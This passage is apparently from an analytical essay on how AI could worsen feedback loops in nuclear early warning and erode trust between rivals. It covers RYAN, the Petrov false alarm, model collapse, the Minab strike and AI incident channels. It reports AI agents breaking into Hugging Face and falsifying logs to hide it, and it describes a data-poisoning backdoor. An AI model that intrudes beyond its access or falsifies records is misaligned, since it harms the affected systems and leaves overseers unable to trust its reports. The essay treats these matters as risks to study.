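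Much of the public record comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published Moscow's orders in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). Officers in London had to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, follow the movements of senior officials, locate shelters, and find out whether church leaders and bankers had received a warning. Moscow also wanted to know whether the price paid to blood donors was rising, although British donors were unpaid. East German intelligence also took part, and its files describe a later catalogue of 292 indicators.

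A lit window at the Ministry of Defence could mean war planning or cleaners. Moscow could not tell the difference or estimate q because it did not know how many windows were lit on ordinary nights, or how often such signs appeared when nobody was planning a war.

According to Gordievsky, the officers in London did not expect an attack. But they had to report regularly and did not want to seem inattentive, so they sent Moscow the alarming details it had asked for. These reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. Stations in several capitals worked from similar instructions, so their reports could agree without being independent.

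A KGB computer model added to the fear. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a February 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015, describes how the model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered 60 percent adequate and 70 percent desirable. By 1984 the model put the Soviet Union at 45 percent. If the figure had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

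The model measured relative strength, so it could not detect an American plan to attack. A country can grow weaker without anyone intending to attack it. People had chosen the factors and weights, so the score depended partly on their judgement of what mattered. Andropov and his colleagues already feared that the United States was pulling ahead, and the score reflected that fear.

Soviet leaders had further reasons for concern in 1983. In March, Reagan announced his plan for missile defence. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington got even worse. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which would leave Soviet leaders only minutes of warning.

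In November, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, Moscow told its stations on the night of 8 November that American bases had gone on alert. The report was false, but Moscow suggested that the alert might be the start of preparations for a first strike and asked the stations to look for more evidence.

The advisory board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had raised their readiness, and that this included some nuclear-capable aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against putting Western forces on higher alert in response. The board thought his advice was fortunate but based on instinct, without good guidance. If NATO had responded with a real alert, the officers collecting intelligence for RYAN would have had a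 true indicator to report.

The board concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. It criticised a 1984 American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified records in *Able Archer 83* (2016), thinks the danger was serious. Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact records in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that Soviet intelligence understood Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still being built. Vojtech Mastny had also doubted in 2009 that the exercise brought the two sides close to war.

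The evidence that RYAN reinforced itself inside the intelligence services is stronger than the evidence that it nearly caused a war. Officers had an incentive to report alarming signs regardless of how Andropov interpreted Able Archer. But Soviet leaders also had sources outside this feedback loop. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing an attack. If Soviet leaders trusted his reports, they served the same purpose as an independent sensor in the Bayesian example.

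### Petrov and the NORAD alarms

Technical false alarms in the same period had different causes, and the people on duty needed different evidence to dismiss them.

| Date | False report | Cause | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Data from a simulated attack entered the live system at NORAD | Satellite and radar sites saw no missiles |
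| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles, at times 220 or 2,200 | A faulty chip changed zeros into twos in messages from NORAD | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors saw no missiles |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | A satellite mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines | Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm |

American fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during a false alarm in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines during another in June 1980. Both errors arose in computers or communications equipment rather than in the satellites and radars, so officers could settle the matter within minutes by asking the people who ran those sensors what they had seen. If software had merged all the data and displayed only the result, officers might have had nobody to ask about the original readings.

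Petrov, the duty officer at the centre that received the satellite data, had less evidence. The computer rated its warning as highly reliable, and ground radar could not yet have detected any missiles. He reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He later said he had been only about half sure the alarm was false.

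Petrov thought an attack that small was unlikely, and his estimate of the satellite's false-alarm rate was higher than the computer's estimate. Meanwhile, RYAN was leading Soviet officials to consider an attack more likely even before any alarm. An officer who took RYAN seriously could have reported an attack from the same data. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed, since a country might begin a war with a small strike on command centres.

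Most false alarms never got this far. In an October 1980 Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 occasions in eighteen months when American officers had conferred about a possible missile threat, only a few of which went to the next stage. Horowitz and colleagues note that there is no known case of an accidental war, and that nuclear states have devoted vast resources to avoiding accidents. This record is evidence against a high gain for this loop, but it is weaker evidence about a crisis or a system with fewer independent checks, because crews dismissed most of these alarms in peacetime and had several people and sensors to check with.

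### When outputs return as inputs

Shanahan warns that an error in one AI model could spread through others connected to it, and that even a minor one could have much larger effects elsewhere. He also worries about language models used outside the nuclear system, because their text may enter nuclear assessments without anyone saying where it came from. He cites no documented nuclear case.

In a hypothetical case, an image-recognition program labels a farm building as a missile garage, with 70 percent confidence. An analyst who has hundreds of labels to check approves it. The database stores the label but not the confidence level. A scheduling program then sends satellites over the building more often, and the new images show trucks. A language model drafts a summary that mentions continued activity at a known missile site. Later, engineers retrain the image-recognition program on approved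 labels, including the mistaken one. An officer could then find four records that agree, even though they all derive from the program's first uncertain label.

Analysts find more suspicious activity at sites that satellites pass over more often. Suppose two missile bases are equally active, and one pass in ten shows something suspicious. If the first base gets 80 passes and the second gets 20, analysts will find eight suspicious events at the first and two at the second. A program that assigns future passes in proportion to past finds will keep the 80 to 20 split. One that always chooses the site with the most finds will send all 100 passes to the first base, which will then seem busier than before. Dividing finds by passes corrects the error, because it gives both bases the same rate of one in ten.

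Police departments ran into this problem earlier. Programs such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police stopped using in 2020, used crime records to predict where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models the process as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Police go to the neighbourhood whose colour is drawn at random. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols, even if the difference in crime is small. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it. The feedback loop disappears if the program gives less weight to discoveries in places where it was already likely to send police.

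Real patrols have given less clear results. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between patrols planned by an algorithm and those planned by human analysts. Two of them co-founded PredPol. The experiment also could not show whether the analysts' plans suffered from the same feedback, so it is evidence that the algorithm did not make bias worse, but weaker evidence against a feedback loop.

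Retraining on a model's own output can also do damage. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each new language model on text from the previous one. The models got steadily worse and first lost rare cases, which are what a warning system exists to recognise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the old data. In their simple mathematical model, error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last, as in a feedback loop with a gain of 1. If developers keep the original data and add to it, the error levels off and never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level.

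People can also carry the error from one round to the next. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. The participants called 53 percent of the groups sad, a slight bias. An AI trained on their answers called 65 percent sad. New participants who saw the AI's answers went from calling about 50 percent of the groups sad to calling 56 percent sad. The bias did not grow this way when people learned from other people. An accurate AI made participants more accurate.

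The experiment used quick judgements about faces rather than intelligence reports, and a trained analyst with more time might be less easily swayed. But ambiguous satellite images also produce uncertain labels, and software has the most to learn from a slight human bias when labels are uncertain. The result with the accurate AI shows that the loop can spread good judgement as easily as bad, so much depends on the quality of the first labels.

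### Training on simulated attacks

Retraining cannot make up for the lack of data from real nuclear attacks. The Arms Control Association warns that warning software trained on simulations instead could overfit, or learn patterns peculiar to its training data. A program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might pick out signs that mean nothing in practice. It could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

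Simulated surprise attacks are also a poor guide to the situation officers are most likely to face. A real nuclear attack would probably come during a war or a serious crisis, with conventional missiles already in the air and forces moving on both sides. A program that has learned to distinguish a nuclear attack from normal peacetime activity may not be able to distinguish it from the military activity of a crisis or conventional war.

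Testing has the same difficulty. If a system raises no false alarms in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. They could get that many from less than four years of ordinary operation by counting each hour as a trial, but hardly any of those hours would fall in a nuclear crisis. A simulator could produce 30,000 crises in a day, but if it contains a wrong assumption about what a crisis looks like, every run will repeat the mistake and the trials will not be independent.

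A rival could also tamper with the training data. Even without tampering, developers can measure the rate of false alarms fairly well in peacetime but have to guess what it would be in a crisis, when it would matter most.

### The Minab school strike

In a recent conventional war, old intelligence passed through a fast, partly automated process. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

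By October 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes an inquiry that had been almost complete for months. Most of what is public therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The school and a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps were part of the same compound in 2013. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the military's official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Repeated reviews that start from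 the same old record can make an error look well confirmed, just as a second sensor can when it repeats the first one's false alarms.

CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had flagged old records that needed checking, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move faster (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later.

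Accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped identify points of interest together with the Pentagon's Maven Smart System but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither of these last two accounts shows that Claude suggested the school.

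Later in the year, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven had also helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

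These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before any AI processed it, and nothing public shows that an algorithm chose the school or misread an image of it. AI seems to have contributed by speeding up the work and giving people a reason to think that something else had done the checking. The officials may have wanted to blame software, and Palantir had an obvious interest in deflecting that blame, so how much each cause mattered will stay uncertain at least until the Pentagon publishes its report.

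Minab shows that a known correction can sit for years in one system while another keeps using the error. In a nuclear crisis, officials would have far less time to find the correction, and the one who needed it might not know it existed. As far as anyone has shown, the mistake at Minab did not produce further false intelligence, so the case did not involve a feedback loop.

### AI as a filter of false alarms

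The filtering and fault-finding software that Agahi describes could also reduce how many false alarms reach officers. Spotting faulty sensors could be especially useful, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a filter removes nine out of ten false alarms and wrongly discards one in 100 real ones. With the base rate still at one in a million, the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. But the system would detect 98 percent of attacks instead of 99, and that loss matters most to a government that depends on launch on warning.

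Such software would have helped more with some past false alarms than with others. In June 1980, a program that looked for unusual readings would probably have flagged missile counts that jumped around without any matching tracks. In September 1983, software that compared the signal with known launches might have shown that the satellite was detecting sunlight, but only if it also had examples of sunlight at that angle. The 1979 data would have been harder to catch because its makers had designed it to resemble an attack, so a filter that judged tracks by speed and shape would probably have let it through.

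A filter also doesn't help when officers misunderstand a real launch. Agahi points out that detecting a launch differs from deciding whether it is a threat, which takes knowledge of the political and military situation. And if all the sensors send their data through one filter, a fault in it will affect all their data, creating the kind of shared error the filter was supposed to remove.

AI is easier to justify as an additional check than as the only route to the officer's screen. In response to Minab, for example, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some. That claim comes from someone close to the product, but a program that looks for reasons to doubt a record can only add work if it is wrong, while one that discards warnings can hide an attack.

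### Independent sensors, provenance and separation

These figures support spending money on making sensors independent before making them more accurate. In the earlier example, a second sensor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms gives only 2 percent certainty that an attack is real. Raising its detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would hardly change that, but making its false alarms independent of the first sensor's would raise the figure to 99 percent. To keep satellites and ground radar independent, a warning centre would have to show officers each sensor's result separately, even if AI also merged them. The models that interpret the sensors would also need different training data, because otherwise they could make the same errors.

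Judging whether reports are independent also requires knowing where their information came from. Provenance is a record of a claim's origin and everyone and everything that handled it. For the farm building in the invented example, it would show the image's date, the program's 70 percent confidence in its label, and that the later reports all depended on that label. Officers or software could then count the four reports as one. Shanahan recommends that American leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He warns that there may be no time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

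Disclosure alone may not be enough. In CNN's account of Minab, commanders had alerts that records were old and approved the targets anyway. A provenance record would protect better if an expired source automatically lowered an assessment's confidence, or if an officer had to check the source before the assessment could go further. Under time pressure, officers will want exceptions to such rules, and the exceptions would come just when people's assumed base rate is rising.

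The Arms Control Association proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, so an early-warning error could not pass directly into the authorisation system. The Soviet Perimeter system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, did close to the opposite by letting sensor readings help trigger a transfer of launch authority.

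Keeping the two systems separate uses up perhaps a minute or more of the few minutes a president has. It also doesn't correct earlier errors. If all the information about an attack comes from one fused display, the person between the systems can only copy it from one to the other. To stop a false alarm as the American officers did in 1979, that person would need a line to the satellite and radar crews and the authority to wait for their answer.

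## How trust between nuclear rivals erodes

An officer who doubts a missile warning can call the crew that runs the sensor, but a government has no similar way to check what a rival is doing with AI. Satellites can photograph new missile silos, but they can't show whether software filters the rival's radar data or ranks its targets. Zeledashvili concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

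When planners lack information about a rival, they tend to assume the worst, as they do in an arms race. To protect themselves, they reveal less about their own systems and cut back on visits and data exchanges. The rival then has less evidence that they are harmless, so it also assumes the worst and hides more.

### Trust as a belief about motives

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as a belief about what the other side wants. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit the partner. A state's trust in its rival is therefore its estimate of the chance that the rival is trustworthy, and two governments that dislike each other can still trust each other a good deal.

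Suppose a state is deciding whether to tell its rival how it uses AI in missile warning. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the state gains 10 if the rival is trustworthy and responds in kind, loses 30 if the rival uses the information to plan an attack, and gets zero if it stays silent. If t is the chance that the rival is trustworthy, sharing the information is better than staying silent only when 10t is greater than 30(1 − t), which means t must be above 0.75.

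The state starts with t at 0.5. The rival then promises that a human will always decide on nuclear use. Either kind of state can easily make this promise, so a trustworthy one would make it 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 90 percent. By Bayes' rule, t rises only to 0.51. Suppose the rival instead invites foreign observers to its command exercises. A trustworthy state might do this 60 percent of the time, but an untrustworthy one only 10 percent, because the observers could notice preparations for a first strike. The invitation raises t to 0.86, which is enough for openness.

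Kydd calls such a gesture a costly signal. It restores trust only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating it. If being trusted is worth 10 to a trustworthy state and 20 to one that plans to exploit that trust, the first must lose less than 10 by making the gesture and the second must lose more than 20. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Western governments took this seriously because a country planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks.

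AI allows fewer gestures of this kind. If a state lets a rival study its warning software, the rival's engineers could learn how to fool it, which harms a peaceful state as much as an aggressive one.

Secrecy by itself should not reduce trust much, since trustworthy and untrustworthy states both keep their nuclear software secret. Trust falls when something suspicious happens and the state responsible will not or cannot explain it. If an unexplained intrusion into a military network is twice as likely to come from an untrustworthy rival as from a trustworthy one, one intrusion lowers t from 0.5 to 0.33 and a second, independent one lowers it to 0.2. An invitation to observers, which would have been enough before the intrusions, would then raise t only to 0.6, short of the 0.75 needed for openness.

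Kydd himself is more optimistic than this loop suggests. He argues that governments that update their beliefs rationally are more likely to reach correct beliefs about each other than false ones, because trustworthy states can usually find a way to prove themselves. On this view, lasting mistrust is a sign that at least one side deserves it. This is a serious objection to the idea that mistrust reinforces itself, but it depends on gestures that the other side can see. Satellites could confirm that Soviet tanks had left, but not that a state had removed a program from its command centre.

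### What inspectors could check

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile. Cheating on a large scale would have required factories, transport and years of work, so inspection results stayed useful for a long time.

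A software inspection could be out of date within the hour, because engineers can replace a program after the inspectors leave or run a second copy elsewhere. The same computers can switch from filtering radar data to drafting strike options within hours. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, reports that academics have discussed controlling computing power, data centres, data and skilled staff as stand-ins for AI capability. These are poor stand-ins here, because a program that filters missile tracks may need little computing power. Wehsener and colleagues also find it unclear whether rules should cover the technology or its uses.

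Rules about use would let inspectors look at the people and equipment around the software instead:

- Procedures: a state could show its written rules for confirming a warning, such as a requirement for a second type of sensor. Documents are easy to fake, so they would mainly help inspectors decide what to look for.
- Staffing: a centre that has replaced officers with software needs fewer desks and a smaller training school. Rebuilding a trained staff takes years, so this evidence would last longer than a look at the code.
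- Exercises: observers could watch a simulated alarm, see who makes each decision and time it. If the observers chose when to insert the alarm, the hosts would find it harder to stage a performance.
- System architecture: inspectors could trace whether any connection runs from the warning computers to the launch network. A physical gap that a person has to bridge is easier to confirm than a line of code.

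A state could still hide a second, automated route to launch, and officers who approve whatever appears on their screens would pass all of these checks. The checks could show that people are present and have time to act. That wouldn't prove that they judge independently, but it would be stronger evidence than a promise. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, recommends that governments use official talks to discuss keeping human control, while experts use unofficial talks to work on practical ways to assure human oversight. This division makes sense because experts can explore what an inspection might reveal without committing their governments to one.

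### Pledges on human control and the end of New START

France, Britain and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, but these pledges are national policies that a later government can change. The Arms Control Association notes that the Biden administration repeated the American pledge in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision and left both countries free to use AI in warning, intelligence and planning. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) greatly overstates its scope by describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

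Four people who attended earlier talks in Switzerland that year told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In Kydd's terms, they could infer little about American intentions from the proposal, since a government trying to hold China back might have made the same one.

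In late 2025, more than 110 states supported a Mexican-led UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. Such resolutions are not legally binding. India told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a UN conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

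Older agreements have meanwhile weakened. In May 2026, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without consensus, the third in a row to do so. A UN panel later voted 150 to seven for a resolution calling on the nuclear powers to meet their disarmament obligations under the treaty. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The NPT remains in force but has no rules on AI.

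New START expired in February 2026. By then it provided little reassurance, because inspections had stopped in 2020 due to the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty never covered software, but its inspections and data exchanges gave American and Russian officers regular contact that could have supported talks about AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that American officials want any replacement to include China, since the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

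At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue. Analysts called the declaration vague, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. But it includes Russia, which has not joined the French, British and American pledge or the one between Biden and Xi.

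| Step | What it commits states to | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American pledge, 2022 | Human involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Not a participant |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not a participant |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nothing binding | Voted against |
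| US–China agreement on AI talks, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Not a participant |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no mention of AI | Signed |

None of these steps gives anyone a right to inspect, so a state could keep every promise in the table and still hide how much its officers depend on AI.

### Forged messages and poisoned data

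Even an honest signal helps only if the other side believes it is real. A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording fabricated with AI. In March 2022, a deepfake video appeared to show Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he denied it the same day. A more convincing one in a nuclear crisis might show a leader announcing a mobilisation.

Fake videos may do more damage by making real statements easier to deny than by provoking an attack. A government is unlikely to launch missiles because of a video on the internet, and official messages travel over encrypted channels that are much harder to imitate. But a leader who publicly promises restraint normally faces consequences for breaking the promise. If he can later dismiss the recording as fake, those consequences are weaker, and his rival has less reason to believe the promise. Legal scholars call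 the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend".

Wehsener and colleagues apply the same term to data poisoning, in which an attacker secretly alters the data that an algorithm learns from or receives. For example, an attacker could take pictures of missile launchers with a small painted mark, label them as trucks, and add them to a training set. The program might learn that the mark means "truck" and still pass ordinary tests, because the test pictures don't contain the mark. The owner would discover the problem only when marked launchers appeared.

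The possibility of poisoning can do harm even if nobody has tampered with anything. An officer can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault, a real event or sabotage, and in a crisis sabotage would itself suggest that an attack was coming. Wehsener and colleagues warn that such doubts could paralyse decision-makers or lead to unintended escalation. Players in their tabletop exercise already had more confidence in human advisers than in machine ones. That preference might protect them from a poisoned program, but not if the human advisers relied on the same data.

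An attacker can also be too confident in its own sabotage. The Arms Control Association warns that a state confident it has poisoned a rival's systems might take dangerous risks. In Schneider and colleagues' wargames, teams that held a secret way into their neighbour's NC3 behaved in much this way.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Investigators can take weeks to trace a cyberattack, and their conclusion may depend on intelligence they can't publish. Until they finish, the victim has to guess whether a rival government, a criminal or an ally's spies were responsible. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have added the possibility that no human ordered the attack.

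Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 incident report. Neither case involved a nuclear system.

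If AI agents from a Chinese company broke into an American contractor that maintains early-warning radars, Beijing might not know about it for days. If it then said that nobody had ordered the intrusion, Washington would learn almost nothing, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. Logs might settle the matter, but they are poor evidence if the agents may have falsified them. Once governments know that such accidents happen, a guilty state can more plausibly claim one, which makes an innocent state's denial harder to believe.

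Lindsay thinks covert control of nuclear command would be hard even for a skilled attacker, so a takeover of a launch system in this way is very unlikely. Contractors, satellite operators and ordinary military networks are easier to hack, and an intrusion there could still look like preparation for an attack.

### Cooperation without trust

Rivals that both fear an accidental war can cooperate without trusting each other. A government about to test a missile has good reason to tell its rival, even if it thinks the rival is aggressive, because the message makes a mistaken retaliation less likely and reveals little. In the earlier example, suppose the loss from cooperating with an untrustworthy rival is 1 instead of 30. Cooperation is then worthwhile whenever t is above about 0.09. After two suspicious intrusions lowered t to 0.2, a government would still give its rival notice of missile tests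 but would not open its warning software to them.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, they promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agent's intrusion into a warning network could fall under that promise. The agreement has no expiry date, but China is not a party to it.

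Even when both rivals fear accidents, a state that thinks the other is more afraid may prefer to preserve the danger as a way to apply pressure, as in Schelling's example of climbers tied to one rope. Chinese officials have also long suspected that safety arrangements would let American ships and aircraft operate closer to China at less risk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

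The two governments may now be more worried. The Los Angeles Times reports that shared alarm over Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic, helped revive the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026. The governments made progress that year despite a dispute over AI chips, which is some evidence that rivals in AI can still cooperate on accidents.

### Hotlines and notification

The hotline between Washington and Moscow began with teleprinters, because text gives translators time and leaves fewer misunderstandings than a conversation. It has never been the red telephone shown in films, which makes it a poor target for voice deepfakes.

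A hotline can deliver a message within minutes, but the recipient may not believe a denial of an attack, because an attacker would also send one. A message is more useful if it includes details the recipient can check, such as the launch site and path of a missile fired by mistake. Details of a software accident are much harder to check from outside.

Officials also have to get the information to the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

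The new channel between the United States and China has a narrower purpose, which is to handle AI incidents. Officials from the two countries held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced the channel and further talks. Their announcements, set out in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ little except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not given a starting date or explained which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would share.

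Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed AI, but he announced few concrete results.

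Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent as one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a silent intrusion into a radar contractor might not count, although it could damage trust between nuclear rivals more. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

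A government that loses control of an AI agent could give its rival modest evidence that the intrusion was not espionage by reporting it before the rival finds it. A state using the agent to spy would rarely want to give up the chance to stay hidden. An admission made a week after the rival discovered the intrusion would be much weaker evidence. Prompt reporting therefore matters even when no missiles are in the air, and it depends on companies noticing what their agents have done.

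### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce suspicion without necessarily limiting weapons. Wehsener and colleagues group possible measures into promises to restrict certain uses of AI, common standards, education for policymakers and better crisis communication. Rules for how drones and other autonomous systems behave near each other would combine promises to restrict use with common standards.

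The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their ships had been shadowing each other at dangerously close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. It did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity.

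These rules worked without much trust because a captain could see a violation for himself and respond to it. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It could require drones to identify themselves, keep their distance from missile launchers and submarines, and respond to a common warning signal. The Arms Control Association calls for autonomous weapons that switch themselves off if they lose radio contact with their operators.

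Armed forces would resist some of this, because a drone that broadcasts its identity is easier to shoot down, and one that switches off when it loses contact is easy to defeat by jamming. Switching off would suit underwater drones poorly, since they are out of contact much of the time. A state could also blame a deliberate approach on a software fault. Holding the owner responsible whatever the cause, as a navy is for a ship whose steering fails, would make that excuse less useful.

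The model fits software agents less well than warships, which fly a flag and have a captain. An agent on a foreign network may belong to a private company, carry false identification and run on rented computers in a third country. An agreement could still require governments to help trace such an agent and shut it down when another state asks. The victim would learn more from a government's willingness to help than from a denial, although a government might refuse only because the investigation would expose its own spies.

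## What happens when the loops act together in a crisis

Each of the feedback loops described so far could level off by itself. In a crisis, they would involve the same officers and sensors at the same time, so a change in one could feed another. If a government raises its alert level out of fear, its rival's sensors may detect the activity. After an alarming report, the rival's leaders are less likely to believe a reassuring message.

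### Two loops that feed each other

A small model with invented numbers shows how feedback loops that fade on their own can grow when they act together. In the first loop, country A readies its forces, country B readies its own in response, and A then goes further. In the second, a false alarm inside A leads officers to make their sensors more sensitive, which produces more false alarms. Each loop has a gain of 0.6, so on its own it turns an initial change of 1 into a total change of 2.5 and then stops.

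Now suppose each loop also passes a share c of its change to the other in every round, because a higher alert makes officers lower their alarm thresholds and more alarms make commanders raise the alert. If x is the latest change in the alert level and y is the latest change in sensor sensitivity, then

next x = 0.6x + cy

next y = 0.6y + cx.

Adding the two lines shows that each round multiplies the total change, x + y, by 0.6 + c.

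| Share passed to the other loop (c) | Combined gain | Total effect of a change of 1 |
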